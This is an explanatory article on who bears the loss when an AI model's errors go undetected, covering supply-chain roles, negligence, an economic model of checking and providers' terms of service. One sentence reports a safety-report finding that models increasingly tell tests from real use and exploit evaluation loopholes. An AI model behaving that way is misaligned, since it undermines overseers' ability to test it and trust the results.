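# Who bears the risk when deployers cannot detect an AI model's failures

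## Providers, deployers and errors that go unnoticed

Liability for AI errors is the area of law and contract practice that settles who pays when someone acts on a wrong output from an AI model and a loss follows. The output might be a report that cites a nonexistent study, advertising copy that repeats a protected text, or a program with a security flaw that an attacker can exploit. The law has old rules for machine failures, but they are harder to apply to AI models because a model's errors tend to look just like its correct outputs. A model can present an invented source in the same confident prose as a real one (an error usually called a hallucination), and the business that paid for the model can pass it on to a client before anyone notices. Much of the argument over who should pay depends on whether that business could have noticed the error, and "could have" covers several different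 situations.

### The parties

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is a business or professional that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers, such as an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot or a shop that uses one to answer complaints. Someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer. Both terms come from the European Union's 2024 AI Act, but researchers also use them for companies elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) identified the providers and deployers behind recorded AI incidents and compared those incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator.

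Often another company sits between a model's developer and its deployer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a medical example. A healthcare provider, such as a hospital, hires a company to supply a diagnostic system. That company takes a general model from its developer, trains it further on medical data that a specialist contractor has helped to prepare, and has a software firm write the program around it. Doctors then use the system on patients. The diagnostic company is both a customer of the model's developer and a provider to the hospital, so it may have to cover losses itself if it promised the hospital more than the developer promised it.

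*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the firm in the middle of the chain the "deployer" and the business at the end the "user", but under the AI Act the business at the end is the deployer.

A third party is someone who is harmed by an output and has no contract with the provider. Allmendinger and colleagues review earlier research on incident databases, which found that the people harmed are often not the system's users.

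### An invented consultancy

In this invented example, a small consultancy pays a provider $12,000 a year for access to a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The firm uses the model to produce a client report with sources, an advertisement, and the code for a form on its website that collects visitors' details. Nobody at the firm notices anything wrong with any of them, and some months later the firm faces three losses.

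| Output | What was wrong with it | Who complains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client report | It cites a study that does not exist | The client, which gets a refund | $40,000 |
| Advertisement | It closely repeats a protected text | The copyright owner, who wins an award | $30,000 |
| Web form | A security flaw lets an attacker read what visitors entered | The visitors whose data leaked | $200,000 |

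Together these come to $270,000, or more than twenty-two years of subscription fees. The refund closely resembles a real case. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Deloitte's Australian firm would partly refund the government for a $290,000 report. The report's alleged AI errors included citations of nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

### How a loss travels

The victim usually claims first against the deployer, whose name is on the report or the website. The deployer then tries to recover the loss from parties further up the supply chain. Lawyers call this recourse, meaning a claim by a party that has paid the victim against another party responsible for the same harm. An insurer may cover some of the remaining loss.

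The consultancy's client has the simplest claim, because it has a contract with the consultancy and did not get the report it paid for. The copyright owner and the website's visitors have no such contract, so they need to rely on negligence or strict liability. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Strict liability does not depend on fault. A copyright owner, for instance, generally need not prove that the copier knew about the protected work.

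In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal and industry experts, published a fairly clear statement of how these rules fit together in English law. According to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a summary from the Society for Computers and Law, the Taskforce expects companies to keep allocating most AI risk by contract. Where no contract helps, negligence is the main basis for a claim, and liability without fault arises only in limited product cases. The Taskforce thinks careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It considers developers of general-purpose models less exposed, at least where the harm comes from a downstream use that they could not foresee or that others tested badly. The statement does not bind any court, but Burges Salmon, a law firm whose head of AI advisory sat on the supporting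 expert group, notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements.

To recover its losses from the provider, the consultancy looks first at the terms it agreed to. A warranty is a supplier's promise that its product works or is accurate, and a warranty disclaimer states that the supplier makes no such promise. A liability cap limits the total a party must pay, often to a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim, and it gives no protection against other kinds. Suppose the provider's terms cap its liability at twelve months' fees but include an indemnity for copyright claims that is exempt from the cap. The consultancy could then recover the $30,000 award in full, but at most $12,000 of the remaining $240,000. To recover even that $12,000, it would need a valid claim, which a disclaimer may rule out.

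Such terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), contract allocates loss "between deployer and provider but not to the person harmed". The client can claim its $40,000 from the consultancy however low the provider's cap is. Whoever finally bears the loss has a reason to prevent similar ones.

Insurance protects many businesses less than they assume. They tend to rely on a mix of cyber, technology, directors' and general liability policies. Insurers designed none of these with AI in mind, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, and cover for AI losses varies from policy to policy. An insurer that does pay can usually take over its customer's claim against the provider, but the same cap limits how much it can recover.

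A loss stays with whoever first bore it unless someone else covers it. The consultancy could be left with most of the $270,000. If it becomes insolvent or is not liable, the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission calls cases in which no person is liable for what an AI system did "liability gaps". It does not assume that the law must fill every one of them, since people also cause plenty of harm without being liable for it.

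### What people mean by "undetectable"

An undetected failure is an error that the deployer did not notice before acting on the output, whether or not anyone could have found it. An undetectable failure is narrower, covering only errors that the deployer could not have found with the information and checks reasonably available to it. People tend to conflate the two in argument, and a deployer facing a claim has a strong incentive to do so.

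Nobody detected the false citation in the client report, although anyone with a search engine could have looked for the study in a few minutes. The Law Commission says of lawyers who cite nonexistent cases that checking is not difficult, that the profession knows models invent cases, and that lawyers are responsible for their own statements however they produced them. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, classes such mistakes as errors of commission, which appear on the page, where a reader can compare them with the record.

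Omissions are harder to detect. If the report leaves out the one study that contradicts its conclusion, nothing in the text shows that the study is missing. Williams observes that the only way to find the omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. Similarly, a security specialist could probably find the flaw in the web form, but a proper review might cost the consultancy more than it saved by having a model write the code.

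Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, bases a general claim about legal practice on this difficulty. Yuvaraj hypothesises in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater burden of verification, so the tools will often have negligible value. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply on a Canadian legal website, objects that the claim lacks robust new evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for the parts of a file where it helps. The objection is good for citations, which take far less time to check than to compile, but weaker for omissions and code, where checking becomes more like doing the work itself.

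A professional facing an expensive check still has choices, and Williams lists them:

- turn down the task;
- do it without the tool;
- use the tool only on the parts where its reliability is known and the output is checkable;
- verify everything at whatever cost;
- verify what is practical, accept the remaining risk and sign.

A small firm under time pressure will presumably drift towards the last of these. It is hard to say whether a firm that does so has made every check "reasonably open to it", and the answer may differ between a consultancy and a bank.

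Spending more on checks does not help a deployer that lacks the information needed to detect an error. The advertisement repeated a protected text because the model had memorised it, meaning it had retained the text from training closely enough to reproduce it. A web search might have caught a famous passage, but to catch an obscure one the consultancy would have had to compare the advertisement with the training data, which the provider holds and the consultancy cannot search.

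Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the business at the end of a supply chain may not know of a risk. A company further up the chain may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality. That company may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and appear only when the business uses the system. Only a provider that knew of a fault could have warned its customers. The Law Commission describes a case in which a developer fully tests a system but misses a bias in the training data, and harm follows although everyone involved seems to have acted reasonably.

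Better testing may not close this gap soon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Their concern is dangerous capabilities, so the finding applies only indirectly to everyday errors such as bad advertising copy.

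Public records are also sparse. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with company filings from before and after the event, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The filings did mention the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but of all the matches that the researchers checked and found valid, almost half rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies write these filings for investors, so they are a poor place for a deployer to look for a list of faults.

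Errors of the same type can differ in how detectable they are. The flaw in the web form would also be undetectable in the strict sense if it were a kind of weakness that no reviewer or scanning tool yet recognised. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that users of AI-generated code could face disproportionate liability for vulnerabilities that they "could not reasonably have detected or prevented".

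### Known error rates and unknown errors

A deployer may know that a model makes mistakes without knowing which outputs are wrong. Williams cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those tests are more than two years old, and newer tools very likely do better. But a lower error rate does not make the remaining errors easier to find, and it can make them harder to find.

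Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out what a partial check is worth. Suppose the consultancy's report makes 80 factual claims, two of them false, and a colleague checks five at random. The colleague misses both errors if both lie among the 75 claims left unchecked. The chance of that is 75/80 × 74/79, or about 88%. For a document with *n* claims, of which *f* are false, and a reviewer who checks *b* of them, the chance that the document passes is

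$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

Passing the spot-check is therefore weak evidence that a long, mostly correct report has no errors. If the colleague starts out 50% confident that the report is free of errors, five clean checks should raise that confidence to about 53%. In a report of only ten claims, again with two errors if it is unsound, the same five checks would raise it to about 82%. To reach 80% confidence, the colleague must check five of the ten claims in the short report, but 40 of the 80 in the long one. Reaching 90% takes seven checks in the short report and 53 in the long one.

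The calculation assumes that the reviewer picks claims at random and never misjudges one. Bańka and Chudziak tested it on claims from existing fact-checking datasets, not on real AI-written reports. A sensible reviewer would start with the claims the conclusion depends on, and should catch more of the errors that matter most than random checking would.

In a negligence claim, a known error rate makes harm foreseeable. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats hallucination in legal work as a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. The Law Commission notes that a claimant need not show that the exact mechanism of the harm was foreseeable. It raises the possibility that every harm from an unpredictable system will then count as foreseeable, since with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". The consultancy would therefore struggle to argue that it could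 not have foreseen faulty code from a model. Its better defence is that it took reasonable care, because a defendant who took all reasonable precautions is not in breach even when the harm was foreseeable. That defence would depend on what the firm did to look for flaws in the form and how much a closer check would have cost.

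## How the ability to detect errors bears on who should pay

Economists who write about accident law usually start from the idea that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, a party they call the cheapest, or least, cost avoider. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Calabresi's aim, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) describe it, was to minimise the total cost of accidents, including what people spend on preventing them, insuring against them and going to court. On this view, a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is a waste. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much to put the idea into mathematical form. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes liability's effect on how much care people take from its effect on whether they do the risky thing at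 all.

The principle is easy to apply in extreme cases. The consultancy could have looked up its false citation in minutes, so it should bear that loss. Only the provider could have searched the training data for the obscure text in the advertisement, so the provider should bear the loss in that case. Most errors are harder to assign to one party, because the provider and the deployer can each do something about them.

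Suppose a provider could remove one type of error for $1 million, and 50,000 deployers would otherwise spend $30 each, or $1.5 million in total, checking for it. The provider's fix is cheaper. But if half the deployers already employ someone who can do the check for $5, the total falls to $875,000 and checking is cheaper. A court would need all these figures to decide which party should pay, and it would need new ones for each type of error.

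The parties may not know the figures either. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as those involving dangerous products, which the producer can make safer or the user can handle more cautiously. If neither party knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court will hold liable. Each also has a reason to do too little, because if the other's precautions prevent the accident, neither bears a loss. The paper favours fines for carelessness, whether or not an accident follows. Its analysis fits strangers best. A provider and a deployer have a contract, although neither learns much about the other's costs from a standard online subscription.

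*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which applies Shavell's version of the principle to the AI supply chain, warns that any party with no exposure to the loss will invest too little in preventing it. So if the provider's work and the deployer's checks are both useful, making one of them bear the whole loss will reduce the other's effort.

### An economic model of checking

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this trade-off for hallucinations. It calls the provider the "AI developer" and the deployer the "AI operator". The deployer must choose between a safe act, which gains nothing and harms nobody, and a risky one.

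| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | The deployer's gain from the risky act | 10 |
| *H* | Harm to other people if conditions are bad | 100 |
| *q* | Chance that conditions are bad | 0.3 |
| *d* | The deployer's loss of reputation if harm follows | 0 |
| *p* | Accuracy: the chance that the AI's answer rests on sound information | varies |
| *m* | Chance that a check reveals a hallucination | 0.6 or 0.1 |
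| *k* | Cost of a check | 2 |

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to release a piece of software. Releasing it would earn the firm $10,000, but three in ten such programs have a dangerous flaw, and releasing a flawed one causes $100,000 of harm. The average harm is therefore $30,000, so a firm that had to pay for the harm would not release the software without more information.

The firm asks an AI model whether the program is safe. With probability *p*, the answer rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is a hallucination, which De Chiara and colleagues treat as a coin toss. Because a coin toss is right half the time, 80% of answers are correct when the accuracy *p* is 0.6. After a "safe" answer, the firm can pay for a check, which reveals a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm. A firm that finds a hallucination therefore ignores the answer and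 is left with only what it knew before asking.

The values of *m* and *k* capture much of what people mean by an undetectable error. An invented citation has a high *m* and a low *k*. An error that no reasonable check would reveal has an *m* close to zero. In an earlier version of the paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) give the example of an AI-designed bridge too low for the ships that must pass under it. An engineer could spot this error by comparing the design with the project's requirements.

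A check's *m* can also vary widely between documents. Bańka and Chudziak's calculation showed that five random checks are far more likely to reveal an error in a short report than in a long one.

### When the deployer is liable

If the deployer must pay for the harm, checking is worthwhile for at least some levels of accuracy when

$$\frac{m}{k} \geq \frac{q(H+d)}{V\,[q(H+d)-V]}$$

In the example the right-hand side is 30/(10 × 20), or 0.15. A check costs 2, so *m* must be at least 0.3.

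The formula follows from the payoffs when the answer is "safe". If the answer rests on sound information, the firm gains 10 and nobody is hurt. If it is a hallucination, it contains no information, and releasing the software loses 20 on average. Unchecked release therefore breaks even when one "safe" answer in three is a hallucination, which happens at an accuracy of about 0.59. A check is worth most at that point, because without it the firm has no strong reason to release or withhold the software. The check reveals a share *m* of the hallucinations and saves 20 each time. Since a third of the "safe" answers are hallucinations, the check is worth about 6.7 × *m*, which covers its cost of 2 only if *m* is at least 0.3.

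With a good check, where *m* is 0.6, the firm's behaviour depends on the accuracy of the AI:

- below about 0.47, it does not use the AI, because too many errors would get past even a careful check;
- between about 0.47 and 0.78, it checks every "safe" answer before releasing anything;
- above about 0.78, it relies on the answer unchecked, because fewer than one "safe" answer in six is a hallucination and the check costs more than it saves.

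When the check is poor (*m* = 0.1), the firm never checks. It uses the AI's answers unchecked if their accuracy is above 0.59 and does not use the AI below that. Making this firm liable does not improve its checking and affects only whether it uses the output.

De Chiara and colleagues show that, for a given level of AI accuracy, a liable deployer makes the socially best choice in each of these situations. The deployer receives the gain and pays for the checks and the harm, so what is best for the deployer is also best overall. The best choice is sometimes to rely on unchecked answers, because checking is not always worth the money.

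### When the provider is liable

The provider can, however, spend money to raise accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues assume that customers know the technology's baseline accuracy but cannot see how much a provider has invested in improving it, since training data and model designs are often secret. Customers will not pay extra for an improvement they cannot see, so a provider that is free of liability invests nothing extra.

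A liable provider has a direct reason to invest in accuracy. If the deployer does not check, harm occurs when the program is flawed and the model hallucinates the answer "safe". This happens with probability *q*(1 − *p*)/2, so the provider's expected bill is 15 × (1 − *p*), and each percentage point of accuracy saves it 0.15. The provider will keep investing until the marginal cost of accuracy reaches *qH*/2, which is 15 here. This is still slightly too little investment, because better answers also help the deployer, and including that benefit makes accuracy worth 17 in the example.

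The drawback is that, with no reputation to lose and no harm to pay for, the software firm deploying the AI would act on every "safe" answer without checking, however unreliable the AI was. The provider could protect itself only by charging so much that such a firm does not buy.

Suppose accuracy starts at 0.6 and a good check is available. If the deployer is liable, each use is worth about 1.4 on average, after subtracting the cost of checks and the remaining harm. Without checks, it is worth only 0.2. Provider liability would have to raise accuracy to about 0.67 to do as well, and higher if the improvement cost anything. With the poor check there is no trade-off, because the deployer would not check under either rule and only a liable provider would improve the AI.

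The paper's main result is that making the deployer liable can be better than making the provider liable only if it leads the deployer to check. If neither is liable, the outcome has the faults of both rules, since the deployer acts recklessly and the provider invests nothing.

A deployer's concern for its reputation can partly substitute for liability. In the example, a loss of reputation worth more than 33 would stop the firm from releasing software based on an answer it knew to be a hallucination, even if the provider had to pay for the harm. A hospital or law firm may well face a loss that large. But such a deployer can also become too cautious. If it knows that it would not check the model's answer when the provider is liable, it may refuse to make an AI-assisted decision that a liable deployer would have checked and made.

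### Splitting the loss, or excusing deployers who check

One compromise is to divide the loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a 2026 Colorado law that allocates fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. In the economic model, each side's effort depends on its share of the loss. If the software firm paid for half of the harm, the provider would invest until the marginal cost reached 7.5 instead of 15. The firm would check only if *m* were at least 0.6, twice the previous minimum. The best split depends on whose effort is worth more, so no single percentage will suit both a false citation and a hidden security flaw.

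De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule, resembling negligence, under which the deployer is liable unless it checked, in which case the provider pays. This rule gives deployers too strong a reason to check, although it looks like a fair way to handle undetectable errors because a deployer that did its best would not have to pay.

| Who pays for the harm | Deployer with a good check (*m* = 0.6) | Deployer with a poor check (*m* = 0.1) | Provider invests until marginal cost reaches |
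|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Checks between 0.47 and 0.78, relies on unchecked answers above that | Never checks, relies on unchecked answers above 0.59 | 0 |
| Provider | Never checks | Never checks | 15 |
| Provider if the deployer checked, otherwise the deployer | Checks up to about 0.89 | Checks up to about 0.91 | 6 (good check) or 13.5 (poor check), but 0 once the deployer stops checking |

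The firm with the poor check now pays 2 for a check that misses nine hallucinations in ten, at accuracy levels where it would never have checked for its own benefit. It does so to protect itself from liability.

The provider invests less in accuracy as the deployer's checks improve, because the deployer stops more of the hallucinations that the provider would have had to pay for. *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell, 1983) describes a similar response between injurers and victims, in which whoever acts first considers how the other will react. De Chiara and colleagues find that better checking can leave accuracy inefficiently low.

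For the rule to work, a court must also be able to establish that the deployer checked and, unless the deployer has a reputation to protect, what it found. Otherwise the software firm could check, discover a hallucination, release the program anyway and leave the provider liable. The figures in the table assume that the court can see the result of the check. De Chiara and colleagues accept that litigating such questions may be unreasonably expensive. But where courts can establish these facts, the rule further narrows the circumstances in which plain deployer liability is best.

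### Why the best rule changes as AI improves

At very low accuracy, nobody should use the AI for a risky task. At middling accuracy, making deployers liable can be best, because their checks prevent a lot of harm. Once accuracy is high enough that checking is wasteful, only the provider's investment can still reduce harm, and De Chiara and colleagues find that provider liability is always better. In the example, provider liability becomes the better rule at an accuracy somewhere below 0.78.

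The accuracy at which checking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on what is at stake. If the harm in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, a good check would remain worthwhile up to an accuracy of about 0.98. The same AI model could therefore be reliable enough to use unchecked for one task and not for another, so it would be a mistake for the law to switch from one rule to the other on a particular date.

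For tasks with little at stake, the paper favours provider liability from the outset. If the possible harm were only 20, the average harm would be 6 and the gain would be 10, so the firm would be right to act on a "safe" answer without checking it, no matter who had to pay for the harm. Much routine office work is probably like this.

If the remaining errors also become harder to find, *m* falls as accuracy rises. That would strengthen the case for provider liability, at least if customers still could not tell how accurate the model was.

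### Testing the assumptions

De Chiara and colleagues assume that the deployer has a reputation to protect but the provider does not. Real providers lose customers when their models make embarrassing mistakes, and customers learn something about accuracy from published tests and their own experience. The paper finds that if deployers could observe accuracy perfectly, making them liable would give both sides the right incentives, because they would pay more for a more accurate model. The argument for provider liability therefore weakens as deployers become better able to judge accuracy. It is weak for false citations, which customers notice and complain about, and much stronger for memorised text or security flaws, which may go unnoticed for years.

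*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) offers a counterexample to the claim that a provider free of liability invests nothing. In its model, an AI firm makes a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients, and a doctor is liable if relying on the tool leads to the wrong treatment. A modest increase in this liability can simply make the doctor use the tool less for those patients. If liability rises beyond a certain level, the firm makes the tool more accurate for them, but this improvement can lead doctors to rely on the tool too much.

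The analysis also leaves out negotiated terms. Parties who could bargain freely over who pays after an accident might assign the loss to whoever could best prevent it, whatever the law's default rule. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that this would work well, partly because it is hard to prove whether a deployer checked, but they suggest that a provider's promise to cover copyright claims can commit it to avoiding infringement. A liability cap instead weakens a provider's incentive to prevent harm. The consultancy's provider, for instance, would pay at most 5% of the losses outside its indemnity. If the software firm's provider paid only 5% of the harm, it would stop investing when the marginal cost reached 0.75.

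The model also has just one customer. A real provider can improve its product once and benefit every deployer, whereas each deployer has to pay for its own checks. The figures above therefore understate the case for provider liability.

Finally, the model assumes that the parties can always pay. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines what happens when they cannot, using products such as guns. If users can pay for all the harm they cause and can see how safe a product is, making them liable gives the best result, because they take care and buy products with the right safety features. Users without enough money take too little care and buy cheap, dangerous products. If the software firm had only 20 to lose, its average loss from a release would be at most 6, so it would release the program after any "safe" answer, even one it had found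 to be a hallucination.

For such cases, Hay and Spier propose that the user pay as much as it can and the manufacturer pay the rest. If the software firm paid the first 20, the provider would owe the other 80 and would invest until the marginal cost reached 12. Victims would receive full compensation, and the user would still have some reason to be careful.

This rule can work very badly when users differ, as an example from Hay and Spier shows. A product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer must pay for the harm, it has to charge everyone at least $13. The harmless buyers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain. If users alone are liable and can pay, the price stays at $10 and everybody buys. In the example, society is better off when users alone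 are liable, even if the dangerous users can pay nothing. Providers of general-purpose AI face a similar problem if they cannot tell careful customers from reckless ones and charge both the same subscription.

### The case for making deployers pay

The last example illustrates the best argument for deployer liability, which is that the deployer chooses the use. One customer may ask a general-purpose model to draft a birthday speech, and another may ask it about drug doses. The deployer knows which of these it is doing, who could be hurt and how badly, but the provider often does not. In the economic model, the deployer knows *V*, *H* and *q*, which are needed to work out whether a check is worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues reply that a liable provider can set a price that deters reckless use, but the provider they describe has a single customer whose use it understands.

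Even a deployer that cannot detect any errors can decline to rely on the output. For the software firm with the poor check, each unchecked use at an accuracy of 0.5 would cause an average net loss of 1.5. If the firm were liable, it would rightly decide not to use the AI, but if it could pass the loss to its provider, it would go ahead unless the price deterred it. Being unable to find the error is therefore an incomplete defence, because the deployer still chose to act on an answer it could not verify and expected to profit from doing so.

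This argument supports strict liability for deployers, which goes further than negligence. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to the person doing it, requires precautions costing 80 and still causes harm of 30. Under negligence, someone who takes the precautions does not pay for the harm, so they gain 20 while society as a whole loses 10. Strict liability would lead them to give up the activity. A deployer that checks carefully but uses AI for something it should not be doing is in a similar position. Courts can judge whether a check was adequate more easily than whether a business should have used AI at all.

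The argument holds only if the deployer knows roughly how often the AI is wrong. If the software firm believes the accuracy is 0.7 when it is really 0.5, the firm will expect to gain 1.9 from each unchecked use but will lose 1.5 instead. Liability cannot correct the firm's decision until enough losses have revealed the mistake, and by then other people have been hurt. A deployer that expects to bear its own losses should therefore ask for test results on its own kind of work before it buys, and treat a provider's refusal as a reason for caution.

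## What terms of service say about wrong outputs

Few deployers can negotiate with a provider for test results or better terms. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, two partners at the law firm Goodwin describe three kinds of deal: off-the-shelf terms for individuals and small businesses, enterprise terms for larger companies, and negotiated contracts for only the largest customers. A firm like the consultancy accepts the standard terms, usually by clicking a button, and those terms mostly determine what it can recover for a wrong output.

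### Business terms and consumer terms

Providers write separate terms for businesses and individuals, and a firm can end up under the wrong set. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover team and enterprise products and access through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model, and are "not for consumer use". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, cover individual plans and the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through those plans. If an employee of the consultancy used a personal subscription to write the web form, the consultancy might have no contract with Anthropic.

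The table compares the agreement that OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025 with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| Clause | Business terms (May 2025) | Consumer terms (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | It "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation" | None |
| Warranty disclaimer | Otherwise "as is", with no promise that content "will be accurate" | "As is", with no promise that the service will be "accurate or error free" |
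| Checking | The customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy | The user "must evaluate Output for accuracy" |
| Consequential loss | Neither side pays, with exceptions such as gross negligence | OpenAI does not pay |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments, for both sides | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Indemnity to OpenAI | Covers third-party claims related to the customer's content, its applications or its misuse of the service | Only "a business or organization" gives one |

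OpenAI updated its business agreement on 1 December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A later ConductAtlas record shows that the agreement still excludes liability for consequential loss and limits recovery to twelve months' payments.

Two studies cover a wider range of products. For *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 tools drawn from a venture capital firm's ranking of popular AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two people coded each set by hand. The sample leaves out most enterprise products, so its figures describe the terms offered to individuals and small firms.

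In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms that applied to consumers in the European Union in November 2025 for six services: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, France's Le Chat and China's DeepSeek.

### What the provider promises

A customer who complains about a wrong output must first identify a promise that the provider broke. A precise description of the service would give the customer something to compare the product with, but Pandit and colleagues found no clear description of features in any of the six sets of terms. All six providers reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability. All except Google used the phrase "as is", and Google also disclaimed warranties.

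Newman and Sawicki found that 97.7% of the tools they studied exclude or limit warranties, and 67.4% have a merger clause, under which the written terms replace any earlier promise. If a salesperson told the consultancy that a tool was "99% accurate", a merger clause could prevent the consultancy from suing for breach of that promise.

OpenAI makes one promise to its business customers, that the service will match its documentation. This would help a firm whose access failed or whose software lacked an advertised function. It does much less for a firm that received a false citation, because if the documentation warns that the model makes mistakes, the service still matches it when the model makes one.

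### The duty to check

Verification clauses make the customer responsible for finding errors, even in specialist products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to "always verify" its information and not to rely primarily on it for decisions about patients. Users of OpenAI's financial products must "exercise independent professional judgment". Even very large customers may have this responsibility. OpenAI's agreement for a US government purchasing schedule restricts the use of customers' data more tightly than its ordinary business terms, but uses the same words to make the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs.

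Companies in the middle of a supply chain also pass the duty to check outputs on to their customers, who may not have chosen the model. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind the customer to Anthropic's commercial terms. Each warns against relying on factual statements "without independently checking their accuracy".

These clauses do not distinguish between errors the customer could find and errors it could not. This is fair enough for the consultancy's false citation, but in the case of the memorised text in the advertisement, the firm has accepted responsibility for a check it cannot carry out. Pandit and colleagues make a similar objection on behalf of consumers, who are responsible for outputs but get no guidance on how the model produces them.

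A verification clause also helps the provider in a dispute, because the provider can argue that the customer's failure to check caused the loss. Many providers go further and try to rule out negligence claims altogether. Newman and Sawicki found such terms in 84.9% of their sample. Under some, the user accepts the risk. For example, the Claude consumer terms they collected state that use is "solely at your own risk". Others disclaim all liability for the use of the tool, which is broader than anything Newman and Sawicki had seen in earlier studies of online terms. It is unclear whether courts will enforce the broadest versions.

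### Consequential loss and the cap

Suppose the consultancy loses $200,000 because visitors' data leaked, and tries to recover it from the provider under terms like OpenAI's business agreement. It will struggle to show a breach of contract, since the provider never promised that code the model wrote would be secure. Even if it shows a breach, it still faces the exclusion of consequential loss. This is, roughly, loss that results from what the customer was doing with the service, such as lost profits, rather than a shortfall in the value of the service itself.

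Most of the $200,000 could fall within that exclusion. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers accessed a company's email list through its marketing supplier. A US federal appeals court treated the list's lost value as a consequential loss, so the contract barred the claim. The cost of rewriting the consultancy's form is more likely to count as a direct loss, but it may be only a small part of the total.

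The liability cap applies to whatever remains. The consultancy pays $12,000 a year in fees, so it can recover at most $12,000, or 6% of its loss, and perhaps nothing.

The limit could be lower still, because OpenAI's business cap counts only what the customer paid in the twelve months before "the event giving rise to liability". If the consultancy paid $1,000 a month and had been a customer for three months when the model wrote the form, the cap might be $3,000. The consultancy would argue that the event was the attack, which came later. If nobody notices the error for months, the choice of date can change the cap considerably.

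OpenAI's business terms lift both limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A provider that knew its model often produced a particular flaw and hid it might therefore lose the protection of those limits. But the customer would need evidence of what the provider knew, and most of it would be in the provider's records.

Consumer caps are often tiny. Of the 86 tools that Newman and Sawicki studied, 72 limit the amount of damages:

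- 41 combine the user's payments with a fixed sum. Adobe Firefly, for example, pays up to $100 or three months' payments, whichever is greater;
- 24 allow no more than the user paid;
- seven use only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500.

Terms in 96.5% of the sample also exclude whole categories of damages, such as consequential or punitive damages. Newman and Sawicki conclude that a user bound only by the types of term most tools use would probably recover no more than $100, even after winning.

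Procedural terms make small claims even less attractive. About 55% of the tools require arbitration, and 51% stop users from suing as a group. Ten tools also shorten the time for bringing a claim, most of them to a year. If that year starts when the fault occurs, a customer who discovers a hidden security flaw after eighteen months could have no claim.

### When the customer must pay the provider

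Terms can also make the customer pay for claims against the provider. In Newman and Sawicki's sample, the terms for 75 of the 86 tools require the user to indemnify the provider. Sixty of those 75 list use of the service in general as a trigger, and ten expressly mention AI outputs. Only the terms for Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot indemnify ordinary users for infringing outputs, although several providers promise more to their business customers.

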